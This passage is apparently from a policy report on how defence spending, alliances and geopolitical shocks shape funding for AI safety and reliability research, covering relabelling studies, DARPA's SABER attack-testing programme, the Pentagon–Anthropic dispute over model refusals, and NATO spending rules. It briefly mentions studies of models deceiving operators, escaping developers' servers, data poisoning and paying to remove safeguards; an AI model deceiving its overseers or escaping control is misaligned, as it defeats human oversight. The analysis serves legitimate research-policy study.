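Gao and Ding also tried to connect the scores to the fighting. Five years of data ranked in the same order by number of recorded conflict events as by the next year's dual-use score. But this was one of 32 comparisons, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. The count of events also rose from 184 in 2017 to 13,157 in 2018, when they switched to a conflict database that records events in finer detail.

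The database contains no classified projects, so the study would miss any move into secret defence research and could understate the real change. Gao and Ding describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The study is decent evidence that descriptions of Estonian research shifted toward dual-use technology, but it provides very little evidence of what happened in the laboratories.

### Evidence from publications

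Published papers reflect the work more closely, because scientists have to report what they did. *The geopolitics of knowledge* (Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the world's papers divided among disciplines over five decades. The mix normally changes slowly. Its largest break came in 2001–2003, driven by fields including electronics, computer networks, signal processing, aerospace and AI. More than forty countries showed an unusual shift, but China and Russia did not. Within AI, the growth was in expert systems (programs that apply rules written by people), which had declined during the 1990s.

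Vorobeva and colleagues link the break to defence funding after the attacks of September 2001, but the timing makes this doubtful. Congress needed months to approve new money, agencies needed longer to award it, and scientists usually take a year or more to turn a grant into a paper. Much of the new American research money also went to biodefence, yet Vorobeva and colleagues do not name microbiology among the fields for those years. The spread of the internet and mobile phones, or a change in which conference papers the database covered, could also have favoured the same engineering fields. A break in publications is better evidence of new work than a change in grant wording, but it does not establish the cause.

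### The cost of changing field

Researchers have a professional reason to prefer relabelling their existing work to starting new work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used millions of papers and patents to study what happens when researchers change subject. For papers, it compared the journals cited in a new article with those the same researcher had cited before. The further the researcher had moved, the less likely the new article was to be among the most cited in its field and year. In 2020, roughly 7 per cent of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work reached the top 5 per cent, against about 2 per cent of the most distant. The penalty also applied when an outside event prompted the move, as Covid-19 did for many scientists.

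The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praised the data but raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards or a change in journals' preferences. The reviewer also thought the benefits of changing field deserved more attention. Citations measure influence on other scientists, which is not necessarily what a government wants after an attack; an army, for example, may get great value from a restricted report that almost nobody cites.

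Still, the finding suggests that a shock will mostly move researchers to problems near their own, where switching is easiest but also hardest to tell from relabelling. In AI safety, a researcher who already breaks models' safeguards could fairly easily switch from studying general misuse to studying military systems. A specialist in whether models deceive their operators would have to learn much more before studying the risks of biological weapons.

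Hill and colleagues' method could also help detect relabelling. If the papers from a newly "strategic" project cite the same journals as the team's earlier papers, the work has probably not changed much. Making this comparison for the Estonian projects would give more information about the research than the abstracts do.

### Basic research with military aims

Funders can also attach new purposes to research. Basic research is supposed to pursue knowledge with no particular application in mind. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the US Department of Defense used the term when inviting academics to apply for grants. They collected 7,187 of the department's documents from 2007 to 2023 from a government website of funding calls, then used search software to choose some for close reading. Their examples show what such calls can contain but not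 how common each feature is.

The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals and quoted the usual definition of basic research, but it required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. Its stated goals included new military capabilities and the training of students for the defence workforce. In another call for basic research, the Army Research Office asked for work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and suggested that it could help to aim field artillery. A physicist who won that grant might spend years studying how light behaves without ever working on a weapon. The research would be basic from the physicist's point of view, even though the army had chosen the topic for a military reason.

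A research topic can keep its name while its purpose changes. In the neuroscience section of the 2016 Bush fellowship, officials sought connections between brains and machines that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, they wanted such connections to integrate troops with AI systems, which probably requires different experiments. In a 2013 call for social science, officials replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", which is also the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time. The effect of that edit is harder to judge, because a sociologist could have responded by learning the algorithm or by changing one word in a proposal.

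Widder and colleagues also noticed that officials often praise a technique and then name an obstacle that justifies more funding. Officials came to describe deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, in this way. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and several funding calls excluded it altogether. In a 2020 call, they cited its successes but warned that tiny changes in its operating conditions could easily defeat it. AI safety researchers study the same weakness, so some could apply for such a grant without changing their experiments.

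Widder and colleagues argue that the term "basic" lets academics avoid moral questions about how others will use their results. Their objection would apply even to an old project that a researcher had merely relabelled, because military money builds lasting ties and dependence. Altmann and colleagues worry instead that only purely civilian projects can guarantee open publication. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department and lets researchers publish freely by default, which shows that military money and openness can go together. But its policy allows exceptions, so it is not the guarantee Altmann and colleagues want.

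Funding calls are evidence of the research that officials hoped to fund. To learn what research the funding produced, somebody would have to compare the calls with the winning proposals and then with the published results.

### Whether defence research displaces private research

More defence research could reduce private research if engineers are scarce. A firm with a new defence contract would move engineers off its commercial projects or hire them from a rival, and pay would rise with little increase in total research. But defence money could also increase private research, an effect called crowding in. A laboratory built for a military contract can serve a commercial project too, discoveries spread to other firms, and public money helps firms that struggle to borrow.

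Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is larger. Using data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, they compared how much of their own money firms spent on research with how much the government had paid firms in the same industry for research a year earlier.

A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already thriving or prop up ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked for changes in public funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects. They found them in national defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars, terrorist attacks and who is in power:

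predicted defence research in an industry = national defence research budget × the industry's expected share.

The shares are estimates from American and French data, weighted towards whichever country's patents were more like those of the country being studied. When a country's defence budget jumps, this formula assigns a large increase to aerospace and very little to textiles.

In Moretti and colleagues' preferred estimate, 10 per cent more government money for research led firms to spend about 5 per cent more of their own, so defence funding increased private research rather than displacing it. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of defence research brought an extra $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Data on individual French industries gave a smaller effect of about 3.5 per cent. The journal version, published in 2025, keeps the overall conclusion.

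The main threat to this result is that a war may also lead firms to expect more orders. An aircraft maker might then spend more on research even without a government research contract. Moretti and colleagues checked whether military spending on wages and non-research purchases predicted private research spending. They found that it did not, but they could not rule out the problem completely.

### What happens to public civilian research

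The crowding-in result does not settle whether defence spending displaces public civilian research, because Moretti and colleagues measured how firms spent their own money. Their figures for government-funded research cover only work done by firms, so the main comparison excludes universities and government laboratories. They found that governments had not fully offset higher defence funding for firms by cutting other research subsidies to firms, but this finding does not cover research councils' budgets. They also caution that they did not compare defence with other kinds of public research spending. A defence build-up could lead AI companies to spend more on research while a government cut its AI safety institute to pay for the build-up.

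Public and private research spending can move in opposite directions. OECD (2026) figures show that government research budgets across its member countries fell by 4.1 per cent after inflation in 2024, and that governments shifted money from energy and the environment to defence. The OECD also reports that research spending from all sources grew by 2.6 per cent, with businesses accounting for 73 per cent of the total. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, estimates that EU governments allocated €130.2 billion to research in 2025, 2.4 per cent more than the year before. Inflation would have absorbed most or all of that increase, and the total does not show how much went to defence.

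The OECD's figures are consistent with crowding out but don't prove it. Governments might have cut energy research because a temporary programme ended, or cut research generally to reduce their deficits. The evidence for crowding out would be stronger if civilian budgets had fallen furthest below their earlier trend in the countries that raised defence research spending most.

Relabelling can distort even that comparison. If a ministry moves a €10 million battery programme from its energy heading to its defence heading, recorded civilian research spending falls by €10 million, even though the same scientists may still be working on the same batteries.

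## What a military customer pays for

A defence build-up can fund research that makes AI safer even when no minister mentions AI safety. An army that buys an AI system needs to know whether it works, so it has a reason to pay for tests. Whether paying for those tests counts as funding AI safety depends on which failures the army cares about.

### Customers, patrons and advisers

A military customer is a defence or intelligence body that specifies research, pays for it and uses the result. For example, an air force is a military customer if it orders software to find aircraft in satellite images, sets the accuracy the software must reach and gives the finished software to its analysts.

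Some military bodies pay for research without having a use in mind. In the late 1940s the US Navy's research office supported university mathematicians whose theorems were unlikely ever to have a naval use. This kind of funding is now a small part of defence research. In the 2022 figures that Widder and colleagues cite, basic and applied research together made up less than 10 per cent of the Pentagon's R&D spending. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, so it was at most about 2.5 per cent of the total. Most of the money went to prototypes and to systems in or near service.

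Civilian bodies can also advise the armed forces. If CAISI tests a model and sends the results to the Pentagon, the Pentagon uses work that the Commerce Department paid for. AISI is in a similar position when it works with Britain's defence laboratory. An adviser keeps its budget, at least for a while, if the generals ignore its report, whereas a contractor will probably lose the next contract if the generals don't want its results.

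### The case for expecting safety money

The argument that defence money brings safety money with it goes in steps:

1. Armed forces need systems that work in battle.
2. AI that is unreliable or easy to fool will fail there.
3. Armed forces will therefore pay for testing and for research that makes AI more robust.
4. The resulting methods will also make civilian AI safer.

Armed forces do need systems that work, but they can sometimes buy numbers instead of reliability. The cost of hitting a target with a cheap drone is roughly

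cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit.

If a drone costs $500 and hits its target 25 per cent of the time, each hit costs $2,000. If better engineering and testing raised the success rate to 50 per cent but the price to $1,500, each hit would cost $3,000, and the army would get more hits for its money from the less reliable drone. The calculation is realistic, since *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, describes Ukraine's extensive use of cheap, disposable drones.

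Having more weapons doesn't make up for a failure that kills people on the army's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An army has a strong incentive to pay for preventing such accidents. The incentive is weaker in peacetime, because weapons are seldom used against an enemy, and the officials who bought a system have often moved to other posts before anybody depends on it.

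The evidence that armed forces will pay for testing is mixed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons before they enter service. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees weapons testing to 46 people, about half its previous size, to save more than $300 million a year. A year later Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD directive 3000.09 was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon evidently wants reliable weapons, but it also wants them soon, and testing delays them.

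Some testing methods are dual use, especially when the armed forces and civilians rely on the same language models. But a test of whether one drone recognises one type of tank in snow will help almost nobody except the military customer.

### Research a buyer may not want

A buyer that thinks only of its own budget compares the cost of research with its own losses:

value to the buyer = fall in the chance of failure × buyer's loss from a failure − cost of the research.

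Suppose a ministry is spending $500 million on a fleet of drones, and $20 million of testing would make the whole fleet 10 percentage points less likely to prove useless. The tests save $50 million on average, so the ministry gains $30 million. Now suppose that a study of loss of control also costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The accident would cost the world $100 billion, of which the ministry would bear $5 billion. After the cost of the study, the world gains $80 million on average, but the ministry loses $15 million if it pays for the study itself.

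Real ministries also care about the public, so the calculation exaggerates the gap. It still gives a fair idea of which research a military customer is likely to neglect.

| Research | What a military customer gains | Likely to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Knows whether a system is fit for a mission | Yes, for systems it plans to buy |
| Resistance to attack | Systems that an enemy can't easily fool or disable | Yes |
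| Loss of control | Systems that obey their operators | For systems it uses, but less for AI in general |
| Effects on society | Little | Seldom |
| Publication of results | Help from outside researchers, at the risk of informing an enemy | Depends on the system |

Loss of control is the hardest of these to classify. Commanders care a great deal whether a machine obeys them, so a military customer might well pay to study deception in the models it uses. It has less reason to study whether a model it has never bought could escape from a developer's servers, or whether a system that obeys every order might harm the public.

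Publication is a problem even for research that military customers want. An article on how to fool a drone's camera helps engineers fix the drone, but it also helps enemies evade it. Civilian researchers are therefore least likely to see the most useful findings about a weapon's weaknesses.

### Two American precedents

In 1969 Congress tried to make the Pentagon fund research only as a customer. An amendment named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, barred the Pentagon from paying for any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield thought civilian agencies should support science in general, and the Vietnam War had made military money unpopular at universities. A year later Congress loosened the rule, so that the defence secretary only had to judge that a project had a potential relationship to a military function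 or operation.

The immediate cuts were small. The Pentagon's own review found that only a few per cent of its academic research, by value, failed the test. The amendment had more effect on which new projects officials were willing to start. ARPA had given AI laboratories long grants with few conditions, but it now looked harder for military applications, and in 1972 it transferred twelve university materials research laboratories to the National Science Foundation. Scientists also had a new reason to write a military purpose into their proposals, so part of the change was probably in how they described their work.

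Congress passed the Mansfield amendment out of concern about the Pentagon's influence on science, not in response to a geopolitical shock. But it gives an idea of what happens when the military can fund only research that serves its needs. Research without an obvious military use must then find a civilian funder or stop.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, gave AI researchers far more money and assigned them military customers. DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years and had spent about $1 billion by the end. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage a fleet in battle. The programme was mainly a response to a Japanese plan to build a new generation of computers, which was more a commercial threat than a military one.

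DARPA's targets were mostly for capabilities, such as how fast the vehicle should drive. Critics worried more about reliability. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI would remain unreliable in situations its designers had not foreseen, which are common in war. The vehicle learned to follow a road, but shadows and changes of light confused it, and DARPA abandoned it before the end of the decade. A new head of DARPA's computing office also cut AI spending sharply after 1987. Although DARPA had three armed services as customers, it did not study reliability as a subject in its own right on anything like the scale of its work on capabilities.

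DARPA had a lasting effect on testing. From the mid-1980s, it had teams working on speech recognition run their systems on the same recordings, and the civilian standards body that is now NIST scored the results. The military paid for this measurement, and the whole field could use it. Widder and colleagues cite a study that found the Pentagon's switch from long-term funding to such benchmarks changed the culture of language research.

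### How a customer should ask

A customer can also get poor results by specifying too much. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways in which the US Air Force asked small firms for research. In Conventional competitions, officials described the technology they wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In Open competitions, which started in 2018, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Open winners received about $50,000 for three months of work, while Conventional winners received about $150,000 for nine months.

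Winners tend to be better firms than losers in the first place, so a simple comparison would make both programmes look good. Howell and colleagues got round this by using the way the Air Force chose:

1. Three officials scored each proposal independently.
2. The Air Force ranked the proposals in each competition by their combined scores.
3. It funded them from the top until the money ran out.

Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be similar apart from the award, so the difference in their later outcomes estimates the award's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

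The records cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. The main comparison uses 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme. The averages in the table are calculated from the percentages that Howell and colleagues report.

| Later outcome | Average | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | About 16.5% | +11.4 points | No gain |
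| Venture capital investment | About 6.7% | +12 points | No gain |
| A patent | About 11.3% | +8.9 points | No gain |
| A highly original patent | About 3.6% | +7 points | No gain |
| More awards from the same programme | Not given | No effect | More likely |

The smaller Open awards helped firms more than Conventional awards worth three times as much. A Conventional award increased only a firm's chance of winning more awards of the same kind, which is how a firm can live on research grants without ever supplying the armed forces.

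Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, but this does not explain the whole result. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the gap remained large among the 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition. Among conventional competitions, those with looser descriptions also led to more patents than those with strict ones.

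The study is limited evidence of what armed forces adopt. It counts a later contract as adoption even if the contract was for a different technology, because its data link contracts to firms, not inventions. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research. Most importantly for AI safety, the study does not measure whether a technology was reliable.

The results suggest that a customer for research on AI reliability should describe the failure it wants to prevent and let firms propose the solution. An air force could ask for ways to tell when an image-recognition system's answer is little better than a guess, without specifying the method. It could still require the finished product to pass a strict test before buying it.

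Open competitions would probably do less for research on loss of control. They work partly because a firm can adapt something it already sells to civilians, and because investors see that a small award can lead into a large defence market. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, won its first government contract in an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by 2023. Tools for testing AI could follow that path, but a study of whether future models might deceive their developers has no such market.

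### What defence ministries spend on AI

Widder and colleagues report that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing for fiscal 2024. An unofficial analysis, fedfm's *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, counts $58.5 billion for AI in the 2027 request, but $46 billion of that is for computing infrastructure, so the increase for research is much smaller than the difference between the two totals. The department also requested about $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225 million the year before. The group's job is to develop, test and field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Congress had approved none of the 2027 money by early December 2026.

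These totals don't show how much of the money would pay for testing. If only 1 per cent of the autonomous warfare group's $55 billion went to testing, that would be $550 million, almost 37 times CAISI's funding for 2026, but nearly all of it would be spent on testing the group's own drones.

Britain's published figures give even less detail about AI. In the 2025 defence review, the government promised at least £400 million a year for a new defence innovation body and £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that will connect sensors to weapons, partly with AI. Neither sum is a total for AI or shows how much will go to assurance. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI requires project teams to show that a system is safe for its intended use. This creates demand for assurance, but the cost is part of individual project budgets and is not reported separately.

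Private investors have responded to the prospect of military orders. By one estimate that Bego cites, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. This money funds products, and investors will pay to make a product reliable if the customer refuses to buy an unreliable one.

### DARPA's reliability programmes

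DARPA funds some of the Pentagon's most direct research on AI reliability. It specifies and pays for this research, but the armed services decide whether to use the results, so DARPA is only partly a customer.

One of DARPA's current programmes, SABER, pays a team of contractors to attack military AI as an enemy would. Other contractors give the team details of the ground vehicles and drones it will face, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) explains that SABER exists because the armed forces lack good ways to assess the weaknesses of AI systems they have already deployed. This is some evidence against the argument that need brings testing, because the armed forces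 deployed the systems before they had good ways to assess them.

The known contracts are small. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of $4.7 million. The two awards together equal more than half of CAISI's 2026 funding, but less than 0.02 per cent of the request for the autonomous warfare group.

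Another programme, CLARA, aims to make AI easier to verify by combining machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by explicit logical rules. People could then follow how a system reached its answer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The results might be useful outside the armed forces, for instance in medicine, where doctors also need to check a machine's reasoning.

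AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, comes closest to the interests of civilian AI safety researchers. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists its subjects as interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control, and resistance to attack, and names CAISI among the bodies involved. The programme is the best evidence that a military customer will pay for more than narrow tests of its own equipment. But in June 2026 DARPA was still asking university researchers for ideas, so it is too early to judge how much research on loss of control it will fund.

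Some of DARPA's reliability research has also been public. Its earlier GARD programme, on AI systems that resist deception, produced free software for testing whether small changes to an image cause a model to make mistakes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic exposed a disagreement over what it means for a military AI system to work. The armed forces were already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this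 term, and it refused.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. If that is accurate, the Pentagon passed up research it should have wanted. But this is only Anthropic's account, and an offer made during a contract dispute may have come with conditions.

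In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered its own offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a law on sabotage by an "adversary", calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

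The other law covers risks from "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent and that Claude's training alone could limit military operations.

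The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence for that risk was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery.

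The Pentagon treated an AI system's refusal as a malfunction, though a safety researcher may regard it as a safeguard working as intended. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because troops can't rely on a system that might stop halfway through an operation. But a customer that sees refusals this way may pay to remove safeguards as well as to test them.

The dispute is weaker evidence about testing. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over who decides how to use a model, and a buyer can insist on every lawful use while still testing the model thoroughly. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms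 also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two prohibitions in the court's account.

The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government opposed that request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

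Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. A research institute that got most of its income from one defence ministry would find it much harder to insist on studying risks the ministry did not want to hear about.

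## How alliances shape what gets funded

A country that depends on a stronger ally for its defence sets its own budget but has to consider what the ally wants, much like a research institute with a single military customer. Alliance members also agree on spending targets and pay for joint programmes, and both can change which research a government is willing to fund. A geopolitical shock can therefore affect research budgets in countries far from the fighting.

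### NATO's 5 per cent

Britain's promise to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence by 2035 is part of a commitment NATO members made in June 2025. In their summit declaration, they agreed to "allocate at least 3.5%" to core defence and to "account for up to 1.5%" for related purposes, such as protecting critical infrastructure. Under this wording, a government meets the core target by spending money on its armed forces, but it can meet the other by reporting existing spending under a new heading.

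The declaration gives Russia and terrorism as the reasons for the 5 per cent target. Defence ministers had agreed on NATO's earlier target of 2 per cent in 2006, and heads of government made it a formal pledge in 2014 in response to Russia's annexation of Crimea, according to NATO (2026). Defence spending by the European members and Canada rose from 1.4 per cent of their combined income in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025. In 2025 alone it grew by nearly 20 per cent after inflation. That was three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine but the first year of President Trump's second term. Trump had demanded the 5 per cent target, so it is probably a response to the United States as well as to Russia.

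### Whether AI testing counts

Core defence covers what a national government pays to meet the needs of its own armed forces, its allies' forces or NATO as a whole, but not civil defence. Military R&D counts even if it never leads to equipment. When a project serves both civilians and the military, a government may count only the military part, and only if it can measure or estimate that part.

Suppose AISI and Britain's defence laboratory run a £5 million study of how AI models behave under attack, and £2 million of it pays for tests on military systems. The government could report the £2 million as core defence spending. If nobody could say which part of the study was military, the government could not report any of the £5 million that way.

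The list of related purposes is much looser. Members may count spending to protect critical infrastructure, "defend our networks", ensure civil preparedness and resilience, "unleash innovation" and strengthen the defence industry. The list follows the words "inter alia" (among other things), so other purposes may qualify too. The table applies this wording to some likely cases, but NATO has not published a ruling on any of them.

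| Spending | Core defence? | Related spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an AI system that the army is buying | Yes | No need |
| A military cyber command | Yes | No need |
| Protecting a civilian power grid from hackers | No | Yes, as infrastructure or network defence |
| Testing whether AI models help hackers attack the grid | Only a military part | Probably, for the same reason |
| Research on loss of control | Only a military part | Arguable, as resilience or innovation |
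| Checking a medical system for errors | No | Only on a generous reading of "innovation" |

Cyber resilience therefore fits easily and AI security fits fairly well, but whether the rest of AI safety fits depends on how broadly a government interprets two vague words. Official explanations have not made them much clearer. *National Security* (Jones, 2025), a written answer by a British minister, lists energy security, telecommunications, innovation and countering "hybrid actions", meaning hostile acts short of open war. When a member of Parliament later asked for the guidance, the Treasury's reply, *Defence and National Security* (Murray, 2025), said the definition was on NATO's website, which repeats the list from the declaration. Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) reports that a four-page NATO document defines the category, but calls the definition vague.

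The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* recommends common rules that would count military uses of AI as innovation. The rules would also count private companies' spending on protecting critical networks, which would make the target easier for governments to reach without extra spending of their own. RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns of "creative accounting" and says some members padded their figures under the 2 per cent pledge, for instance with border security and military pensions. NATO's definition does allow pensions, though, so in that case the problem is the rule itself.

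### Why the target favours military testing

Counting towards a target is only useful to an AI safety institute if it helps the institute to get money. Because related spending counts only "up to" 1.5 per cent, a government's total is

counted spending = core defence + related spending or 1.5 per cent, whichever is smaller.

According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), 17 of the 32 members will probably reach 1.5 per cent in 2026, nine years before the deadline, but only five will reach 3.5 per cent. So in most member countries, spending more on civilian resilience does not bring the government closer to the target.

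Britain plans to spend 2.6 per cent of GDP on defence from April 2027 and expects its total, including resilience, to be at least 4.1 per cent, according to Full Fact's *UK defence spending*. The difference is 1.5 points, the most that NATO lets it count for resilience. Another £100 million for AISI's civilian work would therefore leave the total unchanged, whereas £100 million for testing the army's drones would raise it slightly. To reach NATO's 5 per cent target, Britain would have to spend the other 0.9 points on core defence.

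The Netherlands got close to the limit without new programmes. For its first report on related spending, officials went through every ministry's budget for items that fitted NATO's definition and found €17.45 billion, or 1.4 per cent of national income. The rules allow this relabelling, which leaves little reason to create anything just to meet the target, since a new AI testing body costing €10 million a year would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

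A body whose spending already counts towards the 1.5 per cent may still be safer from cuts, especially in a country only just above that level. The incentive could also change in 2029, when members review the plan. If they tighten the definition, some governments will fall below 1.5 per cent and look for projects that qualify. A well-documented programme for testing AI in power stations or telephone networks would then be a good candidate.

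### NATO's innovation programmes

Joint programmes give an alliance more direct control over research, but the sums are small. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) gives start-ups with dual-use technology €100,000 each, and up to €300,000 more if it chooses them for a second phase. It took about 150 firms for 2026, so the first round of grants cost roughly €15 million. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in companies instead of giving grants, has €1 billion from 24 member governments to invest over 15 years, an average of about €67 million a year. The United States, Canada and France do not contribute to the fund.

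Both programmes look for products. One of the fund's first investments was in Fractile, a British company that designs chips for running AI models faster. A company with a tool for finding weaknesses in AI systems could plausibly win support from either, but research on loss of control over those systems would not fit.

NATO's AI strategy is closer to safety research because it addresses loss of control in military systems. In 2021 members adopted principles for using AI in defence, including reliability and "governability", which covers the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. When members revised the strategy in 2024, they called for shared arrangements to test and verify AI across the alliance but did not attach a budget, so most of the cost falls on national defence ministries.

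### The pact between Australia, the UK and the US

AUKUS, announced in September 2021, is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia has estimated the cost at A$268 billion to A$368 billion over about three decades. The pact's second part, Pillar II, covers AI and autonomy, cyber, quantum technology, hypersonic missiles and several other fields. It has no published joint budget for AI, and each country pays for its share out of its own defence spending, so the total cannot be compared with the budget of an AI safety institute.

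The trials give a better idea of what Pillar II pays for. In April 2023 the partners operated drones and ground vehicles together in England, exchanging AI models and retraining them during the exercise. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could continue their missions under attack from lasers, electronic jamming and interference with satellite navigation.

The Australian trial studied resistance to attack, and three countries could learn from tests that one country alone might not have been able to afford. But the partners were testing vehicles for their own armies, so they are unlikely to publish the findings that would most help civilian researchers. Bego notes that Japan hopes to join some of the work, so the pact may eventually influence research beyond its three members.

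### What became of the international network

The United States leads NATO and AUKUS, and its allies depend on American companies for the most capable AI models. If those allies adopt Washington's priorities, the effect should be visible in the international network of AI safety institutes, which began under one American administration and continued under another.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations "that aim to advance AI safety". The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Most are American allies, but Kenya and Singapore have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so the network was not only an alliance project.

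In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. By then the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name. NIST dropped the word from the name of its consortium of companies and universities in May 2026, following a recommendation in President Trump's AI plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

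That sequence fits the idea that allies follow the United States, and a neutral name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. However, there is no direct evidence of such a bargain, and some details suggest that allies don't always follow. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, about four months before the United States did, and Canada and Singapore still call theirs AI safety institutes.

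The network still listed all ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The list does not show whether all ten are equally active, but the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote a paper for the network. American influence was clearest in the network's first joint guidance, which builds on a NIST document about evaluating AI.

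The guidance covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities, make results comparable and keep usable records. These methods work for almost any risk. Testers need comparable results whether they are measuring how much a model helps hackers or how often it deceives its operators. The new name describes evaluation work that the founding institutes already did under the old one, but it leaves out the purpose of the measurements, which gives members more freedom to decide what to measure.

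The three papers reflect the problems of institutes with little money and sensitive results. The French paper recommends starting with the decision that a test is meant to inform, and running cheap tests before expensive ones. The Canadian paper recommends being open about methods but withholding details that could help someone make a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The Singaporean paper covers testing a complete system in realistic conditions instead of only the model inside it, which is close to AI assurance.

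### When allies doubt the guarantee

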